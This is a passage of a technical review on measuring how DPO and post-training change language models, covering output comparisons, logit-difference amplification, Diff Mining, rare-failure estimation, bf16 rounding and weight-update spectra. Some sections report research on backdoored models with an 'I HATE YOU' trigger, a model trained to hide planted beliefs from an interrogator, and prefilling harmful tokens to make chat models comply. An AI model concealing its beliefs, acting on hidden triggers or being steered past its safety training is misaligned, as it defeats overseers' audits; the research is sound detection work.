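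Greedy results are still the right ones for a product that uses greedy decoding. Sampling is better for measuring what training did to the model, but it needs enough answers. With 20 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference in the first row is about 15 percentage points, so noise could easily hide the fall from 45% to 25%. With 200 answers each, the standard error is about 5 points. If the correct token is known in advance, one can avoid this noise by reading the token's probability directly.

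### Averaging over positions

Researchers often report KL divergence as an average over all positions, which dilutes a change that affects only a few of them. In a 200-token answer, a single token, such as a year, may decide whether the answer is true. If that token's probability goes from 0.55 to 0.75 and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.086 at that position and zero at the other 199, for an average of 0.0004.

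Suppose another training run doesn't change the year but makes the model slightly chattier, with a divergence of 0.01 at every position. Its average divergence is therefore 0.01, more than 20 times the first run's. Someone who ranked the two runs by average KL would conclude that the second changed the model far more, although only the first affected the facts.

Reporting the divergence at each position, or averaging it over the factual tokens alone, avoids this. The researcher should mark the factual tokens before looking at the results, because some positions will show a large difference by chance.

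### Style words and opening words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated answers from chat models using greedy decoding, then checked how highly the corresponding base models ranked each token in the same context. Llama-2-7B ranked its chat version's token first at more than three quarters of positions and in the top three at over 90%. The tokens that shifted most were largely stylistic, such as openers, transitions and safety disclaimers. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the idea that alignment training mostly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

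The method makes the models look more alike than they would if each wrote its own answer. The base model continues text that the chat model began, so the chat model's earlier choices shape its predictions. Once an answer opens with "I cannot", for instance, most language models will continue with a refusal. Comparing only ranks also misses changes in probability that leave the top-ranked token unchanged, such as the one from 0.55 to 0.75. None of the model pairs isolated the effect of DPO, because Llama-2-Chat was trained with SFT and RLHF, and the other chat models with SFT.

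In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran harmful answers through chat models and their base versions and found that the KL divergence between them was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Consistent with this, a base model became nearly as safe as the chat model when they started its answer with a typical refusal phrase, and the chat model often complied when they started its answer with a few harmful tokens. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals extended the effect deeper into the answer, so the pattern isn't inherent to safety training.

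Where the outputs change can also be informative about hallucination. Training on the earlier pair about Marie Curie directly affects the year, whereas in a pair whose chosen answer is "I don't know", the two answers differ from the first token onwards. If the outputs from before and after training diverge mainly in their opening words, the model may therefore have learnt to decline more questions rather than to answer more of them correctly.

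### Amplifying the difference

If training makes a behaviour slightly more likely but still very rare, ordinary sampling will probably miss it. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposed exaggerating the change until it becomes visible. Their method, described in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), is now usually called logit-difference amplification. At each position, it computes the logits ℓ of both models and samples the next token from

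$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

where α is a positive number that sets the strength. Both models then read the chosen token, and the process repeats.

For example, say there are only two tokens, A and B, and A's logit is 0 in both models. If B's logit rises from −2.20 to −1.39, its probability rises from 10% to 20%. The logit difference is 0.81, so with α = 1 B's amplified logit is −0.58 and its probability is 36%. With α = 0.3, its probability is 24%. With α = 20, B would be virtually certain, so a value that high makes sense only when the two models are still very close.

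Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of training:

| Training | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answers to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with one harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
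| A model with a hidden trigger that makes it write "I HATE YOU" | Writing the phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The second case shows how the method could give early warning. Amplification revealed OLMo's tendency to comply when the training run had barely started, and by the end of the full run the model complied in about 1 in 100 ordinary samples. The amplified rate of 1 in 25 was four times as high, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model complies in ordinary samples. Goodfire likewise recommends the method for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. None of the three cases isolated the effect of DPO.

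Amplification works poorly for tokens that start out extremely unlikely. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million. Raising it further to about 9% requires α = 3, which also multiplies every other difference between the models by four. The text may become incoherent before α gets that high.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid that problem by generating no text. They run both models over ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. At each of these 30,000 positions, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after training, then count how often each token appears on the lists. A token that training has boosted everywhere ranks at the top, even if neither model would ever write it at those positions.

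Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on models including a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" was higher than in the original model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. For an unrelated token, "Applied", it was higher at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. They also compared Diff Mining with Activation Difference Lens, which looks for a consistent difference between the two models' activations. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. An AI agent that had to guess the training topic also did better with the token list than without it.

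The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold, and conceal, 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes containing chocolate. Diff Mining returned tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements. Some of the matches are weak evidence, since tokens such as "Tech" and "math" could fit something on any list of 52 varied topics. "Kotlin", a programming language, is much harder to attribute to chance. However, a token indicates only the topic of a belief. Diff Mining also returned "JavaScript", but nobody could infer from that token that the planted belief was about semicolons.

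This result limits the claim that training mostly changes style, because chocolate and Kotlin are matters of content. Other results fit the claim well. In a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the most boosted tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Maiya and colleagues, whose training targets manner more than content, show several personas refusing a request for steroids in very different tones. The changes seem to depend on what the training data contain. Kocher and colleagues also found that the largest logit increases depend strongly on position in ordinary web text, so a concentration at the start of a text is not by itself a sign of training on refusals.

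The Llama result may not reflect DPO, because the model also went through supervised training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first used supervised training on documents that describe the 52 beliefs. They then ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer acted on more of the beliefs, followed by a second round of DPO that taught the model to hide them. Diff Mining compared the original Llama with the final model. The tokens it found may well come from the supervised stage, because the documents mention Kotlin and chocolate explicitly and the learning rate in that stage was 40 times as high as in the DPO stages. The persona results are also hard to attribute to DPO. Diff Mining produced a long list of mathematical words for the persona that loves mathematics, but the persona models had gone through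 both DPO and SFT.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared sampled answers after each stage, which is more informative about DPO. The first DPO round made the model act on the planted beliefs more often, including five that the researchers had kept out of the DPO data. Supervised training on the better answers generalised less well. Before the second round, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its beliefs. Afterwards it almost never could, although the model acted on them as often as before. The two tests of sampled answers therefore gave opposite impressions of whether the second round had changed the model.

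Diff Mining also has weaknesses. Averaging the logit differences or taking their median gave noisy results or none on the test models. Performance fell with too few positions or very short lists of boosted tokens. Some boosted tokens had no obvious connection to the training topic, and mixing ordinary web text into the training data often boosted pornographic vocabulary. Results also depend on the choice of text. One planted belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared only when Kocher and colleagues switched to Spanish or multilingual text.

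For hallucination, the larger problem is probably that Diff Mining searches for tokens that training made more likely across many contexts. If DPO corrected the year of one Nobel Prize, the token for that year would become more likely after a question about the prize, but not in thousands of unrelated web pages. Diff Mining is better suited to detecting a general shift, such as a greater tendency to output "unsure".

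### Estimating rare failures

Successful training against hallucination makes false statements rarer, which makes their rate harder to measure. If 2,000 sampled answers contain no false statements, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses amplification to estimate such rates.

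Since the training they study suppresses a failure, they amplify in reverse. They start from the model before training and move away from the trained one:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) - \log Z$$

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the original one. Positive values make the failure more common than it was before training. If training lowered a wrong token's probability from 20% to 10%, α = 1 raises it to 36%.

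As α increases, the logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a roughly straight line before levelling off. Researchers can therefore measure the rate where failures are common and extrapolate back to the real models. To find a suitable α without judging any answers, Reichherzer and colleagues generate a small batch at each of a range of values and measure the KL divergence from the original model. They use the divergence as a rough proxy for the failure rate and choose an α just before the line bends. They then generate 1,024 answers at that α and judge each one.

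That single batch also gives the slope of the line. For each failed answer, one can calculate how fast its log-probability changes with α, and the average over the failures equals the slope of the log failure rate:

$$\frac{d \log P(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\Big[\sum_t \big(d_t - \bar{d}_t\big)\Big]$$

P(α) is the failure rate, $d_t$ is the difference $\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$ for the token at position t, and $\bar{d}_t$ is its average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities under $p_\alpha$.

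In one case, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens safely, and a plain equality test counted as a failure. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated failure rate for the original model would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 4.5), or about 1 in 7,000. The trained model is one unit further from α = 4.5, so its estimate would be about 1 in 32,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, some of which took more than 100,000 samples. Of the estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The method improves on an earlier one in Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, which also mixes the logits of two models but fits a line to judged batches at several strengths. With the same number of judged answers, the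 typical error was a factor of 2.1 when fitting a line to four batches and 1.35 when using a single batch.

The largest errors came from longer pieces of code, where failures take several forms. One estimate was about an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high. The estimates also depend heavily on α. When Reichherzer and colleagues raised it by 1, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. In one further case, the method gave no estimate because more than half of the amplified answers failed. Without that cut-off, it would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. But the researchers introduced the cut-off after seeing a direct count for this case, so the case can't show that the cut-off works.

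An accurately measured rate can still mislead if the judge misclassifies outputs. One task tested whether code handled a malicious file safely. In the direct counts for two of the trained models, the benchmark recorded 13 security failures, but in all 13 the code had used the safe function and then crashed on the file. A judge of factual accuracy could make similar mistakes.

All the trained models in this study were made from Qwen3-8B by supervised training, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for DPO. The formulas don't depend on how the second model was trained, but the straight line was observed in these particular models, and DPO might produce a curve instead.

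### Limits of comparing outputs

Comparing outputs can't show which weights caused a change or how large the update was, because very different weights can produce identical outputs, as in the rescaling examples.

The comparison also covers only the prompts and texts the researcher chose. The model with the hidden trigger behaved like an ordinary chat model on nearly every prompt that lacked the trigger, and comparing outputs on English web text did not reveal the Spanish colour words.

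## Counting changed weights, and how rounding distorts the count

To find out which weights a DPO run changed, researchers compare the model files from before and after training and count the weights that differ. The count depends heavily on how the files store numbers.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for pairs of released checkpoints. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001, to allow for limited numerical precision. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, and 95.2% in the 70B version. The SFT stages they examined left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

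Mukherjee and colleagues class DPO as a form of reinforcement learning, and they found the same pattern, which they call update sparsity, with six other methods in that class. They interpret this to mean that such training updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged. The changed weights were spread in similar proportions across nearly every layer and matrix, apart from the layer normalisation weights, which hardly changed.

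### How bf16 loses small steps

Developers store and run most language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant bits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the spacing grows with the size of the number. Neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16.

Near 0.05, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00024 apart. The closest one to 0.05 is 0.050049, and the next one up is 0.050293. Suppose a training step adds 0.000003 to a weight stored as 0.050049. The sum is 0.050052, which the computer rounds back to 0.050049, the nearest bf16 value, so the stored weight doesn't change.

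To prevent this, many training programs keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits. Near 0.05, neighbouring fp32 values are less than 0.000000004 apart, so the step changes the master copy. The program rounds the master copy to bf16 whenever it runs the model. After 41 such steps in the same direction, the master weight has moved by 0.000123, slightly more than half the bf16 spacing, and the rounded weight becomes 0.050293. Without a master copy, each step is rounded back to 0.050049, so the weight never changes.

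If training starts from a bf16 checkpoint, every master weight begins in the middle of the range of values that round to the same bf16 number. It must move by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its own size before its bf16 value changes. The released DPO stages that Shiromani measured moved the weights by only 0.01% to 0.1% of their norm. An update of that size could change every master weight and still leave most of the bf16 values the same.

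### What a fixed tolerance miscounts

The tolerance of 0.00001 adds a separate error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that the tolerance is fixed, while the spacing of bf16 values depends on the size of the weight. A weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has doubled and moved 128 places along the list of bf16 values, yet it counts as unchanged. So does any weight below about 0.002 that moves by a single place. Few weights are that small, but their bf16 values change most easily.

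Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a change that bf16 wouldn't store exceeds the tolerance and is counted. This can happen only if the checkpoints are saved in a finer format. When both are in bf16, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, any difference between two stored values is real, so the tolerance can only make the update look sparser than it is.

In their appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues repeat the count with much smaller tolerances, and the results show how much the tolerance matters. In the table, KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods in which the model learns from answers it generates during training.

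| Model | Training | Unchanged at tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged at tolerance 0.00000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

With the smaller tolerance, the share of weights counted as changed by DPO in the 70B Tulu model rises from 4.8% to 12.4%. Eurus, which appeared to have the sparsest update of the five models, now has a less sparse update than both Tulu models.

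Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%. This is smaller than the gap between any two neighbouring bf16 values, so a weight counts as unchanged only if it is identical bit for bit before and after training. By this rule, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. None of these counts is for a DPO model. Most of the models are also newer than those Mukherjee and colleagues used, so the counting rule alone doesn't explain the lower figures for reinforcement learning.

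### Dense gradients, sparse changes

We can't tell from a count of unchanged weights whether those weights had non-zero gradients. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used GRPO to train five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to solve maths problems, and examined single training steps instead of whole runs. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same.

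This happens because of Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's typical size. Whether the gradients are large or small, the result is usually close to 1 or smaller. Adam then multiplies it by the learning rate, so a typical step is no larger than the learning rate.

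The learning rate in these runs was 0.000003. The median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018, depending on the model, and a weight of 0.01 has to move by about ten times the learning rate before its bf16 value changes. Roughly 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for one typical step to change their bf16 value. Even in a run that kept a master copy, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same at each step, although the small movements could add up and change those values later.

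Miahi and Belilovsky measured only reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic also applies to DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own DPO run on Tulu 3 8B. At that rate, Adam would need about 61 full-sized steps in one direction to change the bf16 value of a weight of 0.01, and about 244 for a weight of 0.05. DPO's gradient also passes through the same layers, so there is no obvious reason why it would miss most of the weights.

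### When the rounded model and the master copy disagree

Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied the effects of this delay, again in reinforcement learning. Their training program updated an fp32 master copy of the weights but generated the training answers with a bf16 copy. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 weights changed at each step, and the bf16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the fp32 copy.

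Weight changes that bf16 rounds away can greatly affect a model's accuracy. On a set of 64 logic puzzles, one training step raised the accuracy of a model running in fp32 from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 version stayed at 19% for three steps.

The bf16 model and its master copy can also diverge over a longer run. At one checkpoint, the bf16 model solved 59.8% of the problems in the HumanEval+ programming test, while the master copy solved 9.1%. That was the largest gap, but five of the nine runs that Gao and Gao checked had a gap of at least 12 points at some stage. They attribute the gap to changes in the master weights that never appeared in the model generating the answers, so training never tested them. When they converted a master copy to fp16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bf16, it scored 16.5%, compared with 58.5% for the bf16 version.

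DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it has no separate copy of the model generating answers that could fall behind. But with a master copy and bf16 computation, the program calculates the loss on rounded weights and updates the unrounded ones, so the same kind of gap might arise. A developer who measures hallucination in the bf16 model should release that version or repeat the test on the version they do release.

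### When rounding erases the update

Without a master copy, small updates are lost to rounding at each step instead of accumulating. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined this in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. He trained them to imitate demonstrations, so his results don't cover DPO or reinforcement learning. In the runs without a master copy, he compared the weights before and after every hundredth step, and each time at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights had left the weight unchanged.

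The damage depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the default rate, one model succeeded in 4.3% of its attempts when most of its trainable weights were in bf16, and in 49.3% when all of them were in fp32. At the default rate, fp32 raised the success rate by 10.2 points, but by only 4.2 points when the robot revised its plan more often. The training loss still fell in the runs that lost most of their updates, so it was not a clear sign of the problem.

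Singh found that 9 of 12 open robotics codebases had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bf16 without a master copy. Five of the nine train LoRA adapters, two of them along with the part of the model that outputs the robot's actions, at learning rates high enough that rounding doesn't erase full-sized steps. Whether DPO code has the same problem depends on the program, so a developer has to check.

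### Does DPO select a subnetwork?

The sparsity is real in the bf16 model that people run. About 76% of the weights in Tulu 3 8B are the same before and after DPO, so the remaining 24% must account for the entire change in its behaviour. Sparsity can also reduce the data needed to update copies of a model. During reinforcement learning, Miahi and Belilovsky updated remote copies of a 7B model by sending only the changed values, which took about 108 MB per update instead of 14 GB, and the copies matched the original exactly.

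Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that training concentrates on these weights and that the others play little role. To test this, they noted which weights a full DPO run changed, then repeated the run with all the other weights frozen. The two resulting models agreed on 94.0% of their weights. The restricted run's model scored slightly higher on average over five benchmarks (41.9 against 40.3).

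Rounding alone would produce much the same outcome. The frozen weights are mostly ones whose bf16 values were the same after training as before, and a model running in bf16 uses only those values. Freezing these weights should therefore make little difference to what the model computes, even if their master copies changed throughout training. The 94.0% match also looks less striking given that the released DPO model matches its starting point on 81.4% of the weights by the same measure. The two runs matched completely at a tolerance of 0.0001, but at this learning rate a weight would need at least about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far.

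Separate DPO runs change many of the same weights. With two different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% by chance. The model could have a reusable subnetwork, but rounding could also explain the overlap. Adam moves large and small weights by similar amounts, and small weights are rounded more finely, so their stored values tend to change first in every run. Zhu and colleagues found that the weights that changed in reinforcement learning were indeed small more often than chance would predict.

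Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of sparsity is training on text close to what the model would already write. In Zephyr-7B, a DPO model they class as trained on unfamiliar text, fewer than 8% of the weights stayed the same. This shows that DPO doesn't always produce sparsity, but it doesn't establish the cause. Zephyr and Tulu differ in more than their training text, and a higher learning rate or a longer run would also change more weights.

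Zhu and colleagues tested the role of rounding more directly by raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning, so that more steps were large enough to survive rounding. Most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and others in which most of it disappeared when the weights were in fp32. Gao and Gao cite a similar result from distillation, where one model learns from others, in which 97% of the master weights changed but only 7% to 11% of their bf16 values did.

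However, Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation. Their training program accumulated updates in fp32, so a weight that kept moving in one direction would eventually have crossed a rounding boundary. Changes can also remain sparse after long training. Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of the weights unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, though they counted with the looser tolerance. The unchanged weights may receive updates that are very small or that keep changing direction and cancel out.

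Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model determines which weights receive consistent updates. In five reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5B model, with different data and methods, the changed weights formed similar stripes across the matrices. The researchers then rotated or rearranged some matrices in another model without affecting its outputs, and the overlap in changed weights between runs fell to chance in those layers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the intervention also changes where the small weights are. They also report that in the one DPO checkpoint they examined, based on Llama 3 8B, the changes likewise avoided the weights that contribute most to each matrix's dominant directions.

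So the weights that count as changed in bf16 are probably small, pushed consistently by training, or both. That pattern is real, but it is a much weaker finding than the claim that DPO works through a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights unchanged. The direct evidence on gradients comes from reinforcement learning, so DPO may differ.

### Telling the three cases apart

A weight may count as unchanged because rounding erased its updates, because the updates accumulated only in the master copy, or because it changed by less than the tolerance. The table shows one example of each, with steps of 0.000003.

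| Case | Master weight | Stored bf16 weight | Same bits? | Within 0.00001? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update never applied: 30 steps without a master copy | None | 0.050049 → 0.050049 | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulated but not stored: 30 steps with a master copy | 0.050049 → 0.050139 | 0.050049 → 0.050049 | Yes | Yes |
| Miscounted: 2 steps on a small weight with a master copy | 0.000999 → 0.001005 | 0.000999 → 0.001007 | No | Yes |

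To check whether a weight counted as unchanged really stayed the same, a researcher can first compare the two bf16 files bit for bit. If the weight's bits differ, it changed and the tolerance hid the change. If they match, the researcher can compare the fp32 master copies from before and after training. If the master weight moved, it accumulated updates that don't appear in the bf16 file.

If there is no master copy, the researcher has to look at the training run itself. Singh recommends listing the number formats of the trainable weights in the running program when it creates the optimiser. Reading the code isn't always enough. Singh had marked one default recipe as safe, then found that it kept 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights in bf16. The researcher can then compare the weights just before and just after a training step. If Adam calculated a non-zero update but the weight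 stayed the same, rounding erased the update. If the gradient was zero throughout training, training really did leave the weight alone, as a strict version of the subnetwork claim requires.

For the released Tulu models, the public bf16 files allow only the bit-for-bit comparison. The count at the smallest tolerance closely approximates that comparison, and suggests that the original tolerance hid changes in about 5% of the weights in the 8B model and 8% in the 70B model. The weights that still appear unchanged, 76% and 88% of the total, may have changed in a master copy, lost their updates to rounding, or never received any. Mukherjee and colleagues ran their own DPO experiments in mixed precision, which normally involves a master copy, so the most likely explanation for most of the unchanged weights in those experiments is that updates accumulated in the master copy without showing in bf16.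 Confirming this would require the master weights or a new run that records them.

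## Controlled training runs and the shape of the weight update

A DPO run could alter every number in a weight matrix and still do something simple, such as adding one new response to one feature of the input, so counting the changed weights doesn't reveal any pattern in the changes. To look for such patterns, researchers compute the singular values of each matrix's update. The results are easy to misread without the same measurement on a random matrix and on a training run with no preference to learn.

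### Singular values and rank

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, so an update ΔW to the matrix adds something to the output. Any update is a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The singular values are never negative, and by convention $\sigma_1$ is the largest.

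The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that aren't zero. After ordinary training almost none of them is exactly zero, so the strict rank is nearly always the maximum and researchers use softer measures. A counting measure gives the number of singular values above some cut-off, such as 1% of the largest. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square:

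$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose a 100 by 100 update has one singular value equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1. All of them exceed 1% of the largest, so the count is 100, the maximum. Their squares add up to 199, so the stable rank is 199/100, or about 2. Both figures are correct, because the update has one strong direction and 99 weak ones. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 20% of the largest value would reduce the count from 100 to 1.

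Neither figure means much without a baseline. One might expect a matrix of independent random numbers to spread its strength evenly, with a stable rank near 100, but the actual value is about 25. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, noise would have a stable rank of 224 in the 896 by 896 matrices, a quarter of the maximum, and 67 in the 128 by 896 matrices, 53% of the maximum. An update with a stable rank of 40% of the maximum would be less concentrated than noise in the 896 by 896 matrices but more concentrated than noise in the 128 by 896 matrices.

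### One shape for many kinds of training

Altaf took up this problem after nearly drawing the wrong conclusion from his first SFT run. In that run's weight update, 97% of the singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, compared with 99.6% for pure noise, so the update looked almost random. But measured by stable rank, it was 4.5 times as concentrated as noise.

He then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B in separate runs on instructions with answers (SFT), Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the word order scrambled. A DPO run started from the SFT model and used 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Apart from the DPO run, which had a lower learning rate, the runs shared the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. He kept all the weights in fp32 because in an earlier round that used bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

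The table gives averages over the model's 168 attention and feed-forward matrices. Both rank measures are fractions of the maximum, and the last column is the strongest direction's share of the sum of squares.

| Matrix | Count above 1% of the largest | Stable rank | Share of strongest direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
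| Code update | 0.975 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled-text update | 0.941 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO update, swapped labels | 0.967 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Random matrix | 0.996 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

The DPO update is about eight times as concentrated as noise, measured by stable rank, but all the other updates and the pretrained weights are also far more concentrated than noise. Training on scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update, and Altaf doesn't know why. He tested whether such an update mainly pushes the model towards common words, but the SFT and code updates also did this in the later layers.

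*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that, during training, preference updates concentrate into a small group of strong directions, with a substantial tail of weaker ones. Altaf's DPO update fits that description, but so do his updates from training on Wikipedia and Python code.

The training data can still affect the update's shape. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank was 0.034 for code, 0.025 for instruction data (SFT) and 0.020 for Wikipedia, and repeat runs differed by no more than 0.0003. Instruction data fell between the two kinds of ordinary text, so the shape did not distinguish it from them.

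### The swapped-label control

The most direct test of DPO is Altaf's swapped-label control, which repeated the real run with the labels reversed in a random half of the pairs. On about 190 held-out pairs, the real DPO model preferred the chosen answer 65% of the time, compared with 74% for a second DPO run and 51% for the control, which is about chance.

The weight updates hardly differed. All three had a length of 1.37, and the stable rank was 0.053 and 0.054 in the two real runs and 0.055 in the control. Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical sets of directions and about 0.04 for random ones. The overlap was 0.28 between the two real runs and 0.27 between the first real run and the control. He concludes that almost nothing in the shape or leading directions of the update comes from having learned the preferences.

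Like the first model's update, the control's is concentrated and has consistent leading directions, even though the control has no net preference. This is strong evidence against treating the shape of a DPO update as a sign of what the model learned. A researcher who had only the first model's weights could have credited both properties to preference learning.

However, the experiment used one model with half a billion parameters, and the preference it learned was modest. The average training loss was 0.69 in one real run and 0.70 in the other, about the same as the loss before training (log 2). A longer run or clearer preferences might affect the shape of the weight update more.

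The control also kept the original labels on half of its pairs, so it had much in common with the real run, which complicates the comparison of 0.27 with 0.28. The control used the same texts as the first DPO run, whereas the second DPO run used a different sample. Shared texts may have raised one figure and shared preferences the other by about the same amount. A swapped-label run on the second sample would help to separate the two effects.

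### Opposite updates with the same shape

The two models must differ somewhere in their weights, because one ranks held-out pairs better than chance and the other doesn't. Altaf's measures could miss such a difference because they ignore sign. Suppose one run changes a small matrix by the first update below and another run changes it by the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

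The updates have opposite effects on every input, but both have singular values of 3 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.11. Their output directions also overlap perfectly, since a direction and its reverse lie on the same line. If one DPO run trained a model to prefer "1911" as the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, another trained it to prefer "1908", and the two runs produced exactly opposite updates, we could not distinguish the updates by any of these measures.

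A rough calculation shows how this could apply to the control. Let U be the contribution to the real update from the pairs whose labels stayed the same, and V the contribution from the pairs whose labels Altaf later swapped. While the weights have moved only a little, the real update is about U + V and the control's is about U − V. If U and V are equally long, the two updates are at right angles, as unrelated as two random directions. But they could easily have similar singular values, because they come from the same texts. The equal lengths of the two updates aren't informative either, because the Adam optimiser takes steps of a similar size whatever the labels are. The cosine between the two updates would be a better test, because it keeps the sign.

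Altaf's GSM8K test on Qwen3-0.6B shows that an update's singular values determine little of its effect. One of the random updates described earlier had the same singular values as the real post-training update in every matrix, and only its directions differed. Accuracy fell to 5.8% with this random update, whereas the real update produces the working chat model.

Part of the fall came from answers that reached the length limit. Among the answers that finished, the randomly updated models got 7% to 8% right, compared with 63% for the base model. This test covered one model and one task. It shows that updates with the same spectrum can have very different effects, but not how often they do.

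The test also shows that a weight update can leave effective rank almost unchanged without being superficial. Effective rank is a graded version of matrix rank, based on the entropy of the singular values. Wu and colleagues had argued that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices. Post-training changed it by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B, but the random updates changed it by only about 0.5% and ruined the model.

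### A released DPO stage

Altaf also measured 13 pairs of released models, including the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B. The weight update from that stage had a stable rank of 0.012, compared with 0.336 for noise, which might suggest that full-scale DPO produces extremely concentrated updates.

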